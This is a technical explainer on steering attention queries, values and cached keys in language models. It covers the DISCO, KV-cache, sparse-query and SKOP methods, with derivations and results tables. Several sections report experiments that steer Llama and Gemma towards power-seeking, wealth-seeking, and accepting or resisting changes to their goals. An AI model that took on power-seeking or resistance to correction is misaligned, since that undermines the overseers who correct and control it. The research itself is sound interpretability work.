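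$$\tilde o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\tilde A_{ti}\,(v_i+\alpha_v s_v)=\sum_{i\le t}\tilde A_{ti}\,v_i+\alpha_v s_v$$

The queries and keys affect the attention weights. In the score between the current token $t$ and an earlier token $i$, the terms that contain the key vector $\alpha_k s_k$ are the same for every $i$. They cancel in the softmax, as they do when a developer steers the residual stream at every token, so the key vector has no effect. The term $\alpha_q\,s_q\cdot k_i$ remains. Dividing the weight of one token by the weight of another removes the softmax's denominator and leaves

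$$\frac{\tilde A_{ti}}{\tilde A_{tj}}=\frac{A_{ti}}{A_{tj}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha_q\,s_q\cdot(k_i-k_j)}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)$$

Query steering moves attention towards tokens whose keys point in the direction of $s_q$.

Suppose a model is writing feedback on an essay, and one of its attention heads gives a weight of 0.8 to the user's remark that the essay is brilliant and 0.2 to a factual error in the essay. The head dimension $d'$ is 4, the product of $s_q$ with the difference between the two keys is −2, and the strength is 1. The exponent is −2 divided by the square root of 4, which is −1, and $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37. The ratio of the weights therefore falls from 4 to about 1.47, and the weights become about 0.60 and 0.40.

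The factor depends on the keys but not on the original weights, so a token that the head had almost ignored can dominate at a high strength. At strength 3, the ratio in the example is 0.20 and the error gets 83% of the attention. At 6.6, the query strength that Torop and colleagues chose for one of their tests, the error would get more than 99%.

The head's output remains a weighted average of the tokens' existing values, however strong the query steering is. In the limit, the head copies the value of a single token. Value steering has no such bound, because doubling its strength doubles the shift. This may be one reason models tolerate larger strengths on queries than on values. Because query steering only reweights existing values, it can work only if the context contains something worth attending to.

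### Attention-input steering

Attention-input steering adds a vector to the normalised activation $z_t$, which is the input to all attention heads in a layer. It does not add the vector directly to the residual stream, so the change reaches the rest of the model only through the attention output. Torop and colleagues call this Communication Steering, because tokens exchange information through attention. They knew of only one earlier work that used it, as a setting in a hyperparameter search.

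Queries and values are linear functions of $z_t$. If $s_z$ is the mean difference of the attention inputs, the mean differences of the queries and values are its projections:

$$s_q=s_zW_q,\qquad s_v=s_zW_v$$

Adding $s_z$ to the attention input with strength $\alpha$ gives

$$(z_t+\alpha s_z)W_q=q_t+\alpha s_q,\qquad (z_t+\alpha s_z)W_v=v_t+\alpha s_v$$

The keys shift too, by $\alpha s_k$, but this shift cancels in the softmax. Steering the attention input with strength $\alpha$ is therefore the same as steering the queries and values of every head in the layer with $\alpha_q=\alpha_v=\alpha$. DISCO lets the developer set the two strengths separately and leave out some heads.

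The essay example shows what the second strength adds. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for praise and the second for criticism, and the head's other two dimensions are zero. The remark's value is (2, 0), the error's value is (0, 2), and the value steering vector is (−1, 0).

| Query strength | Value strength | Attention weights | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80, 0.20 | (1.60, 0.40) |
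| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71, 0.29 | (0.92, 0.58) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | (0.19, 0.81) |
| 3 | 3 | 0.17, 0.83 | (−2.67, 1.67) |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.17, 0.83 | (−0.17, 1.67) |

Suppose the model's answers become incoherent when the value strength exceeds 0.5. With a shared strength, the developer has to stop at the second row, where the head still copies more praise than criticism. With separate strengths, the developer can raise the query strength to 3 and reach the last row. A shared strength of 3 would move attention just as far but would also push the output to −2.67 on the praise dimension, far outside the range of the tokens' own values.

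### When a key vector does not cancel

The cancellation was known before DISCO. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) pointed out that transformers can drop the key bias, a learned constant that some models add to every key. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved the same result and tested it in RoBERTa and BART. They replaced the bias terms in every attention module with random numbers between −5 and 5. The table gives the accuracy of a large RoBERTa model on three classification tasks.

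| Task | Original | Random key bias | Random query bias | Random value bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 96.4% | 96.4% | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 90.6% | 90.6% | 41.0% | 31.8% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 36.8% |

Changing the key bias made no difference. Random numbers from the same range did more damage in the values than in the queries, which fits what Torop and colleagues later found with steering vectors.

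Llama and Gemma models, including the two in the DISCO experiments, use rotary position encoding. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation at position $i$, the score is $(R_tq_t)\cdot(R_ik_i)$. Adding a fixed vector to every key after the rotation contributes $(R_tq_t)\cdot s_k$, which is the same for all earlier tokens and still cancels. Adding it before the rotation contributes

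$$(R_tq_t)\cdot(R_is_k)=q_t\cdot R_{i-t}\,s_k$$

which depends on the distance between the two tokens and does not cancel in general.

For instance, if three tokens have equal weights and a key vector added before the rotation changes their scores by 1, 0 and −1 because of their distances, the weights change from 0.33 each to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head now gives more weight to some distances than others, regardless of which tokens are there. Real models rotate different pairs of dimensions at different speeds, and in the slowest pairs the shift is nearly the same for every token in a short prompt, so it barely changes the weights.

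Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their equations and write that their arguments extend to it with minor modifications. This is true for the values, which models do not rotate, and for the queries, where the formula only needs rotated keys, but not for the keys under attention-input steering, which adds its vector before the projections and so before the rotation. In a rotary model, attention-input steering is equivalent to steering queries, keys and values with one shared strength.

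This does not affect the measured scores, but it weakens the case for ignoring the keys. Torop and colleagues left key steering out of their experiments because of the cancellation. A key vector added before the rotation could help, or it could cause side effects that DISCO avoids by not steering the keys.

### Steering the stored keys and values

The cancellation also fails when the developer changes only some of the keys, as Contrastive Activation Addition does by steering only the answer's tokens. A model stores the keys and values of the tokens it has read in a cache so that it does not have to compute them again. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, change the cached keys and values of a single token near the end of the prompt. They do this once, in every layer, before the model starts to answer. If $p$ is the changed token, the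 key vector raises or lowers the attention it gets from later tokens. The value vector no longer adds a constant either:

$$\tilde o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\tilde A_{ti}\,v_i+\tilde A_{tp}\,\alpha_v s_v$$

If a later token gives $p$ 5% of its attention, a value strength of 6 shifts the head's output by only 0.3 times the value vector.

Belitsky and colleagues tried to make small models reason step by step. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answering ARC science questions, the best strengths were about 0.3 for the keys and about 6 for the values. The values may need such a high strength because one token receives only a small share of the attention. Accuracy changed little as the key strength varied from 0 to 0.4, so the values probably produced most of the effect.

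Across six models and four reasoning benchmarks, cache steering scored higher than residual-stream steering in 19 of 24 cases. It also made answers much longer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average length rose from 156 to 297 tokens, while accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 76.3% to 75.8%. Longer reasoning was the aim in these experiments, but a developer who only wants less flattery would count the extra length as a side effect.

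Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, tried adding the differences between a cache from careful code and a cache from careless code. Changing both keys and values at strength 1.0 left only 27% of the outputs coherent. Changing only the values kept all outputs from Qwen3-8B coherent up to strength 2.0, and raised the score for defensive programming from 0.60 to 1.93 out of 9. Pustovit attributes the incoherence to rotary encoding, because adding and subtracting keys from different positions mixes vectors that the model has rotated by different angles. The test used only 15 coding tasks and counted an output as coherent if its syntax was valid.

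### Linear separability

Torop and colleagues have a second reason for steering queries and values, besides the control it gives. Separately for each head's queries, values and outputs, they computed the mean activation for examples with a behaviour and for examples without it, then assigned each new example to the nearer mean. In both models and for all four behaviours, a larger share of the query and value spaces than of the head outputs separated the examples with high accuracy. Since steering with a mean difference moves an activation from one group towards the other, they took good separation as a sign that steering would work.

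The difference probably arises because the head output is an average over many tokens, and the head may be attending to something unrelated to the behaviour. A query or value at the last token is a linear function of that token's attention input, which already carries information about the whole text. The projections cannot create linear separability, because any linear classifier on the queries or values is also a linear classifier on the attention input.

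Torop and colleagues found that key spaces also separated the examples better than head outputs did. But by their derivation, adding a fixed vector to every key has no effect. A site can therefore contain clear information about a behaviour and still be useless for steering, as the probe experiments on truthfulness suggested for whole heads. The case for DISCO therefore has to rest on its steering results rather than on separability.

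### The comparison of sites

Torop and colleagues steered the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B towards and away from power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility, which is the willingness to accept changes to one's goals. They also steered truthfulness. The corrigibility questions they chose propose changes that would make the model less helpful, honest or harmless. Some requests are mild, such as putting creativity ahead of accuracy, and others are adversarial. A score of 4 means that the model accepts without considering ethical risks, and 1 means that it refuses.

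For each site, the researchers tried ten evenly spaced strengths, up to the point where 3% of validation answers were incoherent, and kept the one with the best behaviour score. With about 100 validation questions per behaviour, 3% is roughly three answers. To steer layers, they tried both the single most separable layer and all layers. To steer heads, they ranked them by separability and searched over how many to use.

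Steering queries and values together would require a search over pairs of strengths. For these three behaviours, the researchers took the strength that had worked best for each component separately, kept the ratio between the two fixed, and tried ten pairs with that ratio. They may have missed better combinations.

The table gives the average scores on the test questions. Higher is better for promoting a behaviour, lower for suppressing it.

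| Model | Behaviour | No steering | Residual stream | Head outputs | Attention input | Queries | Values | Queries and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Promote power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.49 | 2.62 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 2.98 | 3.11 |
| Llama | Suppress power-seeking | 1.83 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Llama | Promote corrigibility | 1.94 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.99 | 3.29 | 2.93 | 3.49 |
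| Llama | Suppress corrigibility | 1.94 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 1.37 | 1.66 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| Llama | Promote wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.11 | 2.14 | 2.25 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.47 |
| Llama | Suppress wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| Gemma | Promote power-seeking | 1.62 | 2.57 | 2.27 | 2.61 | 1.73 | 2.57 | 2.70 |
| Gemma | Suppress power-seeking | 1.62 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.49 | 1.34 | 1.24 |
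| Gemma | Promote corrigibility | 1.56 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 3.17 | 3.61 |
| Gemma | Suppress corrigibility | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.66 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| Gemma | Promote wealth-seeking | 1.56 | 2.09 | 1.87 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| Gemma | Suppress wealth-seeking | 1.56 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.08 |

One of the three DISCO variants had the best score in 13 of 16 comparisons, eight in Llama and five in Gemma. The comparisons included two tests of truthfulness in each model. The other three were all in Gemma, where steering the MLP output was best for suppressing power-seeking, steering the attention output was best for suppressing wealth-seeking, and steering the attention input gave the best open-ended answers on truthfulness.

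Choosing the best of three variants gives DISCO an advantage over sites that have only one. This matters little, because steering queries and values together still beats all seven other sites in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

Steering the attention input beat residual-stream steering in 14 of 16 comparisons and was the best of the seven other sites in 10. Steering the MLP input had almost no effect. A developer could therefore do somewhat better than with residual-stream steering by steering the attention input, without choosing heads or setting a second strength.

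Steering queries alone was unreliable. It raised corrigibility in Llama from 1.94 to 3.29, but power-seeking in Gemma only from 1.62 to 1.73. Steering values alone did better than steering queries alone in 10 of the table's 12 rows, and steering both did better than steering values alone, also in 10 rows.

The developer with the sycophantic model would care most about suppression, where the advantage is less clear. DISCO was best in all six promotion comparisons but in only four of the six suppression comparisons. The unsteered scores were between 1.56 and 1.94 on a scale that starts at 1, so suppression had little room to show differences between sites. The comparisons did not test sycophancy.

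### Why separate strengths helped

The largest gains came from promoting corrigibility. In Llama, steering queries and values together reached 3.49, compared with 2.99 for attention-input steering and 2.78 for the residual stream. In Gemma, the corresponding scores were 3.61, 3.03 and 2.45. With 179 test questions, a gap of 0.1 could be due to chance, but a gap of 0.5 is very unlikely to be.

The gain in Llama may have come from steering the queries more strongly. Attention-input steering used a strength of 0.214 for both queries and values. DISCO used 1.49 for queries, about seven times as high, and 0.171 for values, a fifth lower.

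Torop and colleagues found the same imbalance when they steered all heads, for every behaviour in both models. Queries tolerated strengths three to eight times larger than values did, and the limit for attention-input steering was close to the limit for values. If queries and values share one strength, the developer has to stop raising it when steering the values starts to damage the text, which leaves the queries far below their limit. For truthfulness, the researchers compared the best strengths instead of the limits, so those results are weaker evidence about the limits.

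This may also explain a result that seems to count against steering queries. *What Drives Representation Steering?* froze the query and key part of attention at every layer while steering refusal, and performance dropped by only 8.83%. Steering the residual stream apparently works mainly through the values. But residual-stream steering must also stay weak enough that the values don't damage the text, so the experiment does not test query steering at the higher strengths DISCO uses.

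Unlike attention-input steering, DISCO also chooses which heads to steer. For promoting corrigibility in Llama, it steered 251 of 1,024 query heads and 70 of 256 value heads. To isolate the effect of the separate strengths, Torop and colleagues also steered all heads. Steering all heads with separate strengths still scored higher than attention-input steering in both models, and choosing heads improved the scores further. They made this comparison only for promoting corrigibility, where DISCO's gains were largest.

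DISCO does not always select a small part of the model. For promoting power-seeking in Llama, the search chose all 1,024 query heads and 160 value heads. The value heads also give less precise control than their number suggests. Four query heads in Llama share each value head, so a vector added to one value head shifts the outputs of four heads at once, compared with two in Gemma.

Value steering beat Inference-Time Intervention, which steers head outputs, in 13 of 16 comparisons, scoring 3.17 against 1.87 for promoting corrigibility in Gemma. The two sites are arithmetically equivalent for a single head, so the advantage must come from how the researchers computed the vectors and chose the heads, or from the sharing of values between heads. As in the comparison of persona sites, the gain may reflect better vectors rather than a better injection site.

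### Multiple choice and open answers

On TruthfulQA, queries and values had different strengths. In the multiple-choice test, the model chose between one correct and one incorrect answer. In the open test, it wrote its own answer, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer was true and whether it was informative. All figures in the table are percentages of 243 test questions.

| Model | Site | Multiple choice correct | Open: true and informative | Open: true | Open: informative |
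|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No steering | 72.0 | 46.1 | 80.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama | Residual stream | 81.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Llama | Attention input | 82.7 | 82.3 | 82.7 | 99.2 |
| Llama | Queries | 84.4 | 65.8 | 71.6 | 92.6 |
| Llama | Values | 79.0 | 83.1 | 85.2 | 96.7 |
| Llama | Queries and values | 84.4 | 80.7 | 83.5 | 95.9 |
| Gemma | No steering | 83.5 | 67.5 | 85.2 | 81.5 |
| Gemma | Residual stream | 84.0 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 97.1 |
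| Gemma | Attention input | 86.0 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 98.8 |
| Gemma | Queries | 86.8 | 75.7 | 79.8 | 94.2 |
| Gemma | Values | 86.0 | 82.7 | 84.8 | 95.9 |
| Gemma | Queries and values | 87.7 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 97.1 |

Query steering did better than value steering on multiple choice but worse on open answers. Torop and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice prompt contains both answers, so query steering can shift attention towards the correct one. In the open test, the correct answer is not in the prompt, so the model has to produce it. The formula for the attention weights supports this explanation, but the researchers did not check which tokens gained attention.

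Some of these differences are tiny. DISCO leads attention-input steering by four questions on multiple choice in each model and by two questions on open answers in Llama. Value and query steering differ by only two questions on multiple choice in Gemma. Their gap on open answers in Llama, 83.1% against 65.8%, is much more convincing.

The separate columns for true and informative answers also show that higher scores did not always mean more truthful models. Without steering, Llama often gave uninformative answers, which count as true if they contain no falsehood. Query steering made it answer more questions, but the share of true answers fell from 80.7% to 71.6%. Among informative answers, the share that were true stayed at about 71% with query steering and rose to about 86% with value steering. Query steering could have improved some answers without raising this share, because the questions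 the model used to avoid may be harder, but most of query steering's gain in the combined score came from answering more often.

### Incoherence as the only general check

The only side effects Torop and colleagues measured were incoherence and, on TruthfulQA, changes in informativeness. They did not test whether steering changed the model's arithmetic, general knowledge or instruction following. They also did not check whether steering one behaviour changed the other three, although they had questions and scoring rules for all four. Their results under the 3% limit therefore show that queries can be steered at large strengths before the text becomes incoherent, but not how steering affects the model's other abilities before that point.

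Accuracy can fall well before coherence does. In a second experiment, Pustovit loaded facts into Qwen3-8B's cache and steered some of the cached values towards a formal style. The model then answered 200 questions that required combining two facts.

| Value strength | Correct answers | Formality score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 73.0% | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 67.0% | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 0.28 |
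| 2.0 | 40.5% | 0.32 |

Steering at strengths up to 0.7 did not reduce accuracy. At 2.0, accuracy fell by almost half, although every output was still syntactically valid at that strength in the coding test with the same model. The two tests used different steering vectors, so they are only loosely comparable, but a developer who checked only coherence might have accepted a strength of 2.0.

Query steering could also reduce accuracy by drawing attention away from the number or instruction that a task depends on, even at a strength that leaves the text fluent. *Don't Lose Focus* concentrates on query steering partly because a single term captures how it reroutes attention.

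## What query steering does to unrelated tasks

Torop and colleagues did not test how steering queries affects arithmetic or other unrelated abilities, and later evidence seems contradictory. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) found that steering queries disturbed later layers far less than steering the residual stream did. But in *Don't Lose Focus*, query steering cut a Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 75.2% to 22.5%. The two studies steer queries in different ways and measure damage differently.

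### Steering sparse query features

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steer the queries of a single middle layer. They train a separate sparse autoencoder on each head's queries. In their Qwen and Llama models, each autoencoder turns a query of 128 numbers into 512 features. They then average the features over examples of behaviour $j$ to get its prototype $c_j$.

To steer, they let the model write a first answer and encode its queries as features $z$. They change $z$ in small steps that raise the probability of the target behaviour $T$, which depends on how close $z$ is to each prototype:

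$$P(T\mid z)=\frac{e^{-\lVert z-c_T\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z-c_j\rVert^2}}$$

Finally, they turn the new features back into queries and let the model continue from there. Differentiating the formula gives the direction of each step:

$$\nabla_z\log P(T\mid z)=2\Big(c_T-\sum_j P(j\mid z)\,c_j\Big)$$

Each step therefore adds a mixture of differences between prototypes. With only two behaviours, $T$ and $O$, the step is $2\,(1-P(T\mid z))(c_T-c_O)$, an ordinary mean difference whose strength falls to zero as $z$ approaches the target.

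Suppose there are two features, the target prototype is at (2, 0), the other prototype is at (0, 0), and an activation is at (0.5, 3). The target's probability is initially 0.12. With a step size of 0.5, one step moves the activation to (2.26, 3), where the probability exceeds 0.99 and the procedure stops. The second feature stays at 3 because it is 0 in both prototypes. An activation that starts at (2.3, 3) does not move, whereas adding the fixed difference (2, 0) would push it to (4.3, 3). Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also tried replacing the features with the target prototype, which would change the 3 to 0 here, but this worked less well.

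### Short, safe and long paths

Their main test is a grid puzzle. The model reads a text map with walls, a start and a goal, and writes a path as a list of cells. The researchers steer it towards the shortest path, the safest path (the fewest cells next to a wall) or the longest path that visits no cell twice. A program checks the answer, so the test needs no language model judge. A path succeeds if it is valid and matches the best path a search algorithm found.

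The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the puzzle. The percentages in the table are out of about 3,050 test grids. A path is broken if, for example, it enters a wall or jumps between cells that do not touch.

| Model | Injection site | Success: short | Success: safe | Success: long | Broken: short | Broken: safe | Broken: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Residual stream | 53.9 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 38.8 | 39.6 | 19.9 |
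| Qwen3 4B | Head outputs | 32.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 57.8 | 18.3 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Sparse queries | 55.5 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 21.0 | 20.1 | 21.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Residual stream | 38.6 | 8.7 | 4.9 | 36.4 | 38.9 | 38.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Head outputs | 38.8 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 39.9 | 48.5 | 40.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Sparse queries | 38.9 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 54.2 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream | 39.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 38.8 | 39.6 | 33.9 |
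| Llama 3.1 8B | Head outputs | 39.2 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sparse queries | 40.4 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 42.2 |

Sparse query steering had the highest success rate in all nine comparisons, but some of the gaps are too small to matter. The clearest gain was for safe paths in Qwen, where it succeeded 15.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for residual-stream steering.

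In Phi and Llama, steering the residual stream broke fewer paths than steering queries did, for every target. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas stress that sparse query steering broke about the same share of paths whatever the target, and they attribute this to its local effect. In Phi, however, that share was more than half. They give no rate for the unsteered models, so we cannot tell how many of the broken paths the steering caused. Two of the residual-stream figures, 38.8 and 39.6, are identical in Qwen and Llama, so one pair may be a copying error.

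The autoencoder itself contributed little to success. The same stepwise method reached 14.8% on safe paths in Qwen when applied to ordinary queries, almost as high as with sparse features. But sparsity made the steps more selective. When the researchers trained the autoencoders without the sparsity penalty, steering towards one kind of path changed the distances to the other prototypes 1.2 to 4.9 times as much. The researchers did not show that this selectivity among the features leads to better paths.

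### Two measures of disturbance

To compare queries with the residual stream, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas first measure how far steering moves the activations in each later layer $\ell$, relative to their length. They average over all $T$ tokens:

$$\delta_\ell=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert \tilde h_t^{(\ell)}-h_t^{(\ell)}\rVert}{\lVert h_t^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

At a fixed strength in layer 17, steering the residual stream moved later activations ten to a hundred times as far as steering the queries did.

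This is a weak basis for comparing side effects. The strength is a step size in the query method but a multiplier in ordinary residual-stream steering. Queries also tolerate three to eight times the strength that attention inputs do, so a developer would probably steer them harder. If the deviation grew in proportion to strength, an eightfold increase would close most of a tenfold gap, but little of a hundredfold one. The measure also counts a vector added to the residual stream as disturbance, even if no later component responds to it.

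The second measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities of the unsteered model, $P_b$, and the steered model, $P_s$. It compares each with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_b\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_s\,\Vert\,M),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,M)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$$

If only two tokens are possible and steering lowers the first one's probability from 0.90 to 0.80, the divergence is about 0.01 with natural logarithms. A drop from 0.90 to 0.55 gives about 0.08.

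Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas plot this divergence and the success rate on the grid task against steering strength. Steering queries gave similar success with a much smaller shift in the output. This comparison is fairer because a reader can compare the two sites at matching success rates.

The advantage is less consistent on TruthfulQA, where fixed vectors were also tested. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both true and informative. The adaptive method in the table is the stepwise one without an autoencoder.

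| Model | Steering | True and informative | Mean divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 67.5 | – |
| Qwen | Head outputs, fixed vector | 67.8 | 0.010 |
| Qwen | Residual stream, fixed vector | 69.1 | 0.107 |
| Qwen | Queries, fixed vector | 70.8 | 0.031 |
| Qwen | Queries, adaptive | 74.1 | 0.002 |
| Llama | None | 73.7 | – |
| Llama | Head outputs, fixed vector | 74.2 | 0.033 |
| Llama | Residual stream, fixed vector | 75.7 | 0.064 |
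| Llama | Queries, fixed vector | 78.7 | 0.082 |
| Llama | Queries, adaptive | 79.3 | 0.001 |

In Llama, a fixed query vector shifted the output more than a fixed residual-stream vector did, although it also improved the answers more. Adapting the query vector's strength to each answer reduced the shift more than tenfold. The method's small effect on the output therefore seems to come mostly from how strongly the vector is applied to each answer rather than from where it is added. The researchers did not try adaptive steering in the residual stream, which might have shifted the output just as little.

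A small disturbance can also mean that steering had little effect at all. In another test, the researchers steered feedback on student code towards six levels of thinking, from recalling facts to creating something new. With a fixed query vector, a Claude model acting as judge classified about 44% of the answers as "evaluate" whatever the target level, and the shares of the other levels barely changed either. With adaptive sparse steering, 27.1% of answers matched the target level, compared with 25.0% for the residual stream.

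Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas measured disturbance only on tasks they were trying to steer. In one grid, steering towards a long path cut the goal cell's share of the attention on the map from 0.312 to 0.115. That may help a model take a detour, but a similar cut could hurt performance on a task where the token losing attention holds the number the model needs.

### How query steering reroutes attention

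*Don't Lose Focus* studies this kind of shift on unrelated tasks. With steering strength $\alpha$ and query vector $s_q$, the score between the current token and an earlier token $i$ changes by

$$\delta_i=\frac{\alpha\,s_q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

Only differences in this shift between tokens affect the attention weights.

For each head, the researchers call the smallest set of tokens that together receive at least 80% of the attention the focus set. All other tokens form the tail. On prompts of about 250 tokens, the focus set usually had fewer than 30. Let $M$ be the share of attention on the focus set. If steering changes every focus token's score by $\delta_F$ and every tail token's score by $\delta_T$, then

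$$\frac{\tilde M}{1-\tilde M}=\frac{M}{1-M}\,e^{\delta_F-\delta_T}$$

Suppose 30 focus tokens share 80% of the attention and 220 tail tokens share the rest. If steering lowers the focus scores by 2 relative to the tail, the odds fall from 4 to 0.54 and the focus set keeps only 35% of the attention. Each tail token still receives only about 0.3%, but together they now supply almost two thirds of what the head copies. This attention rerouting could obscure the one number that a maths problem depends on.

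In a real prompt, each token's score shifts by a different amount. If $\beta$ increases from 0 to 1 as steering goes from off to full strength, the focus share changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\log\frac{M}{1-M}=\sum_{a,b}\pi_a\,\pi_b\,(\delta_a-\delta_b)$$

where $a$ runs over focus tokens and $b$ over tail tokens. The weights $\pi$ are the attention weights at that point, rescaled to sum to one within each set. What matters for the focus share is therefore the change in the score gaps between focus and tail tokens.

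The researchers added a power-seeking vector to the queries of a Llama 3.1 8B chat model while it worked on unrelated prompts. They counted each head at each step of the answer as one case. At a strength of 4, the focus share fell by at least 0.10 in 31% of cases and by at least 0.25 in 10%.

A high attention weight does not prove that a token matters for the task, so these figures alone do not show that the shifts do harm.

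The obvious remedy is to prevent steering from changing any attention weights. This requires a query vector at right angles to every difference between a key and the mean key $\bar k$:

$$s_q\cdot(k_j-\bar k)=0\quad\text{for every token }j$$

But a query vector can act only by changing attention, so one that meets this condition exactly does nothing. An approximate version removes only the directions in which keys vary most. Removing directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation eliminated most of the steering effect on TruthfulQA, although it protected the unrelated tasks. A more useful approach would select which changes in attention to block.

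### Removing only the harmful directions

The proposed solution, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), is designed to keep attention from moving between the focus set and the tail while still letting it move within each set.

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 prompts that cover maths, instructions, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension. For each head, record the keys and split the tokens into focus and tail.
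2. Pair focus tokens $a$ with tail tokens $b$ at random and compute the key differences $\Delta k=k_a-k_b$. Average their products in a matrix $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta k\,\Delta k^\top]$.
3. Find the main directions of these differences, which are the leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. Keep enough of them to account for 90% of the total, and collect them in a matrix $U$.
4. Remove these directions from the steering vector: $\tilde s_q=s_q-UU^\top s_q$.
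5. Calculate each head's risk $R=s_q^\top\Sigma\,s_q/\lVert s_q\rVert^2$. Use the reduced vector in the 20% of heads with the highest risk and the original vector in all others.

The average squared change in the score gap between a focus token and a tail token is $\alpha^2 s_q^\top\Sigma\,s_q/d'$, so removing the main directions of $\Sigma$ from $s_q$ removes most of that change. Because squaring discards the sign of the change, SKOP also blocks steering that would have increased attention to the focus tokens.

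An invented head with two dimensions shows the effect. It reads a factual error in an essay, the user's praise for the essay and a comma. The first two are focus tokens. The error's key differs from the comma's by (4, 0.5), and the praise's key differs from the comma's by (4, −0.5). The main direction is (1, 0), which accounts for 98% of the total. A developer steers away from flattery with the query vector (−0.5, 2), and SKOP reduces it to (0, 2). With a strength of 1 and no scaling by head dimension, the attention weights are:

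| Query vector | Error | Praise | Comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Original, (−0.5, 2) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Reduced, (0, 2) | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Both vectors make the head attend to the error about seven times as much as to the praise, which is the intended change. The original vector also sends more than half of the head's attention to the comma.

Real steering vectors lose little of their length in this step. With SKOP, the focus set lost at least 0.10 of the attention in 10% of cases, down from 31%, and at least 0.25 in 1% of cases, down from 10%.

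SKOP leaves most heads uncorrected because the risk is concentrated in a few of them. On TruthfulQA, correcting 10% of the heads recovered most of the lost accuracy on unrelated tasks. Correcting more than about 20% brought no further gain and slightly weakened the steering.

### Losses at each injection site

*Don't Lose Focus* compares the sites in Llama 3.1 8B on the four behaviours from the DISCO experiments. The first table shows the target effect, with the first three scores on a scale from 1 to 4 and TruthfulQA as the percentage of answers that were true and informative. Besides fixed vectors, the paper tests three methods that adapt to the input. One rotates the attention input instead of adding to it, another steers the residual stream only in relevant contexts, and the third scales selected head outputs by their own activation. The paper also tests LoRA, which fine-tunes the model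 by training small additions to the weights.

| Injection site and method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Corrigibility | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 1.71 | 1.94 | 46.1 |
| Residual stream | 2.49 | 2.10 | 2.79 | 76.8 |
| Head outputs | 2.59 | 2.14 | 2.60 | 66.8 |
| Queries | 2.55 | 2.06 | 3.22 | 66.1 |
| Attention input | 2.91 | 2.25 | 3.01 | 81.6 |
| Attention input, rotation | 2.13 | 2.04 | 2.18 | 56.9 |
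| Residual stream, conditional | 2.04 | 1.92 | 2.28 | 58.2 |
| Head outputs, adaptive | 2.58 | 2.21 | 2.49 | 75.9 |
| Weights (LoRA) | 2.31 | 1.89 | 2.68 | 55.4 |
| Queries with SKOP | 2.51 | 2.10 | 3.19 | 65.9 |

The second table gives percentage accuracy on unrelated tasks. In IFBench the model follows instructions, in ARC it answers science questions, and in HellaSwag it chooses a sensible continuation. Each steered figure is an average over the four steering tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the other four.

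| Injection site and method | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 | 59.6 | – |
| Residual stream | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 | 20.3 | 39.3 |
| Head outputs | 10.5 | 29.1 | 45.2 | 20.6 | 26.4 | 33.2 |
| Queries | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 | 26.6 | 32.9 |
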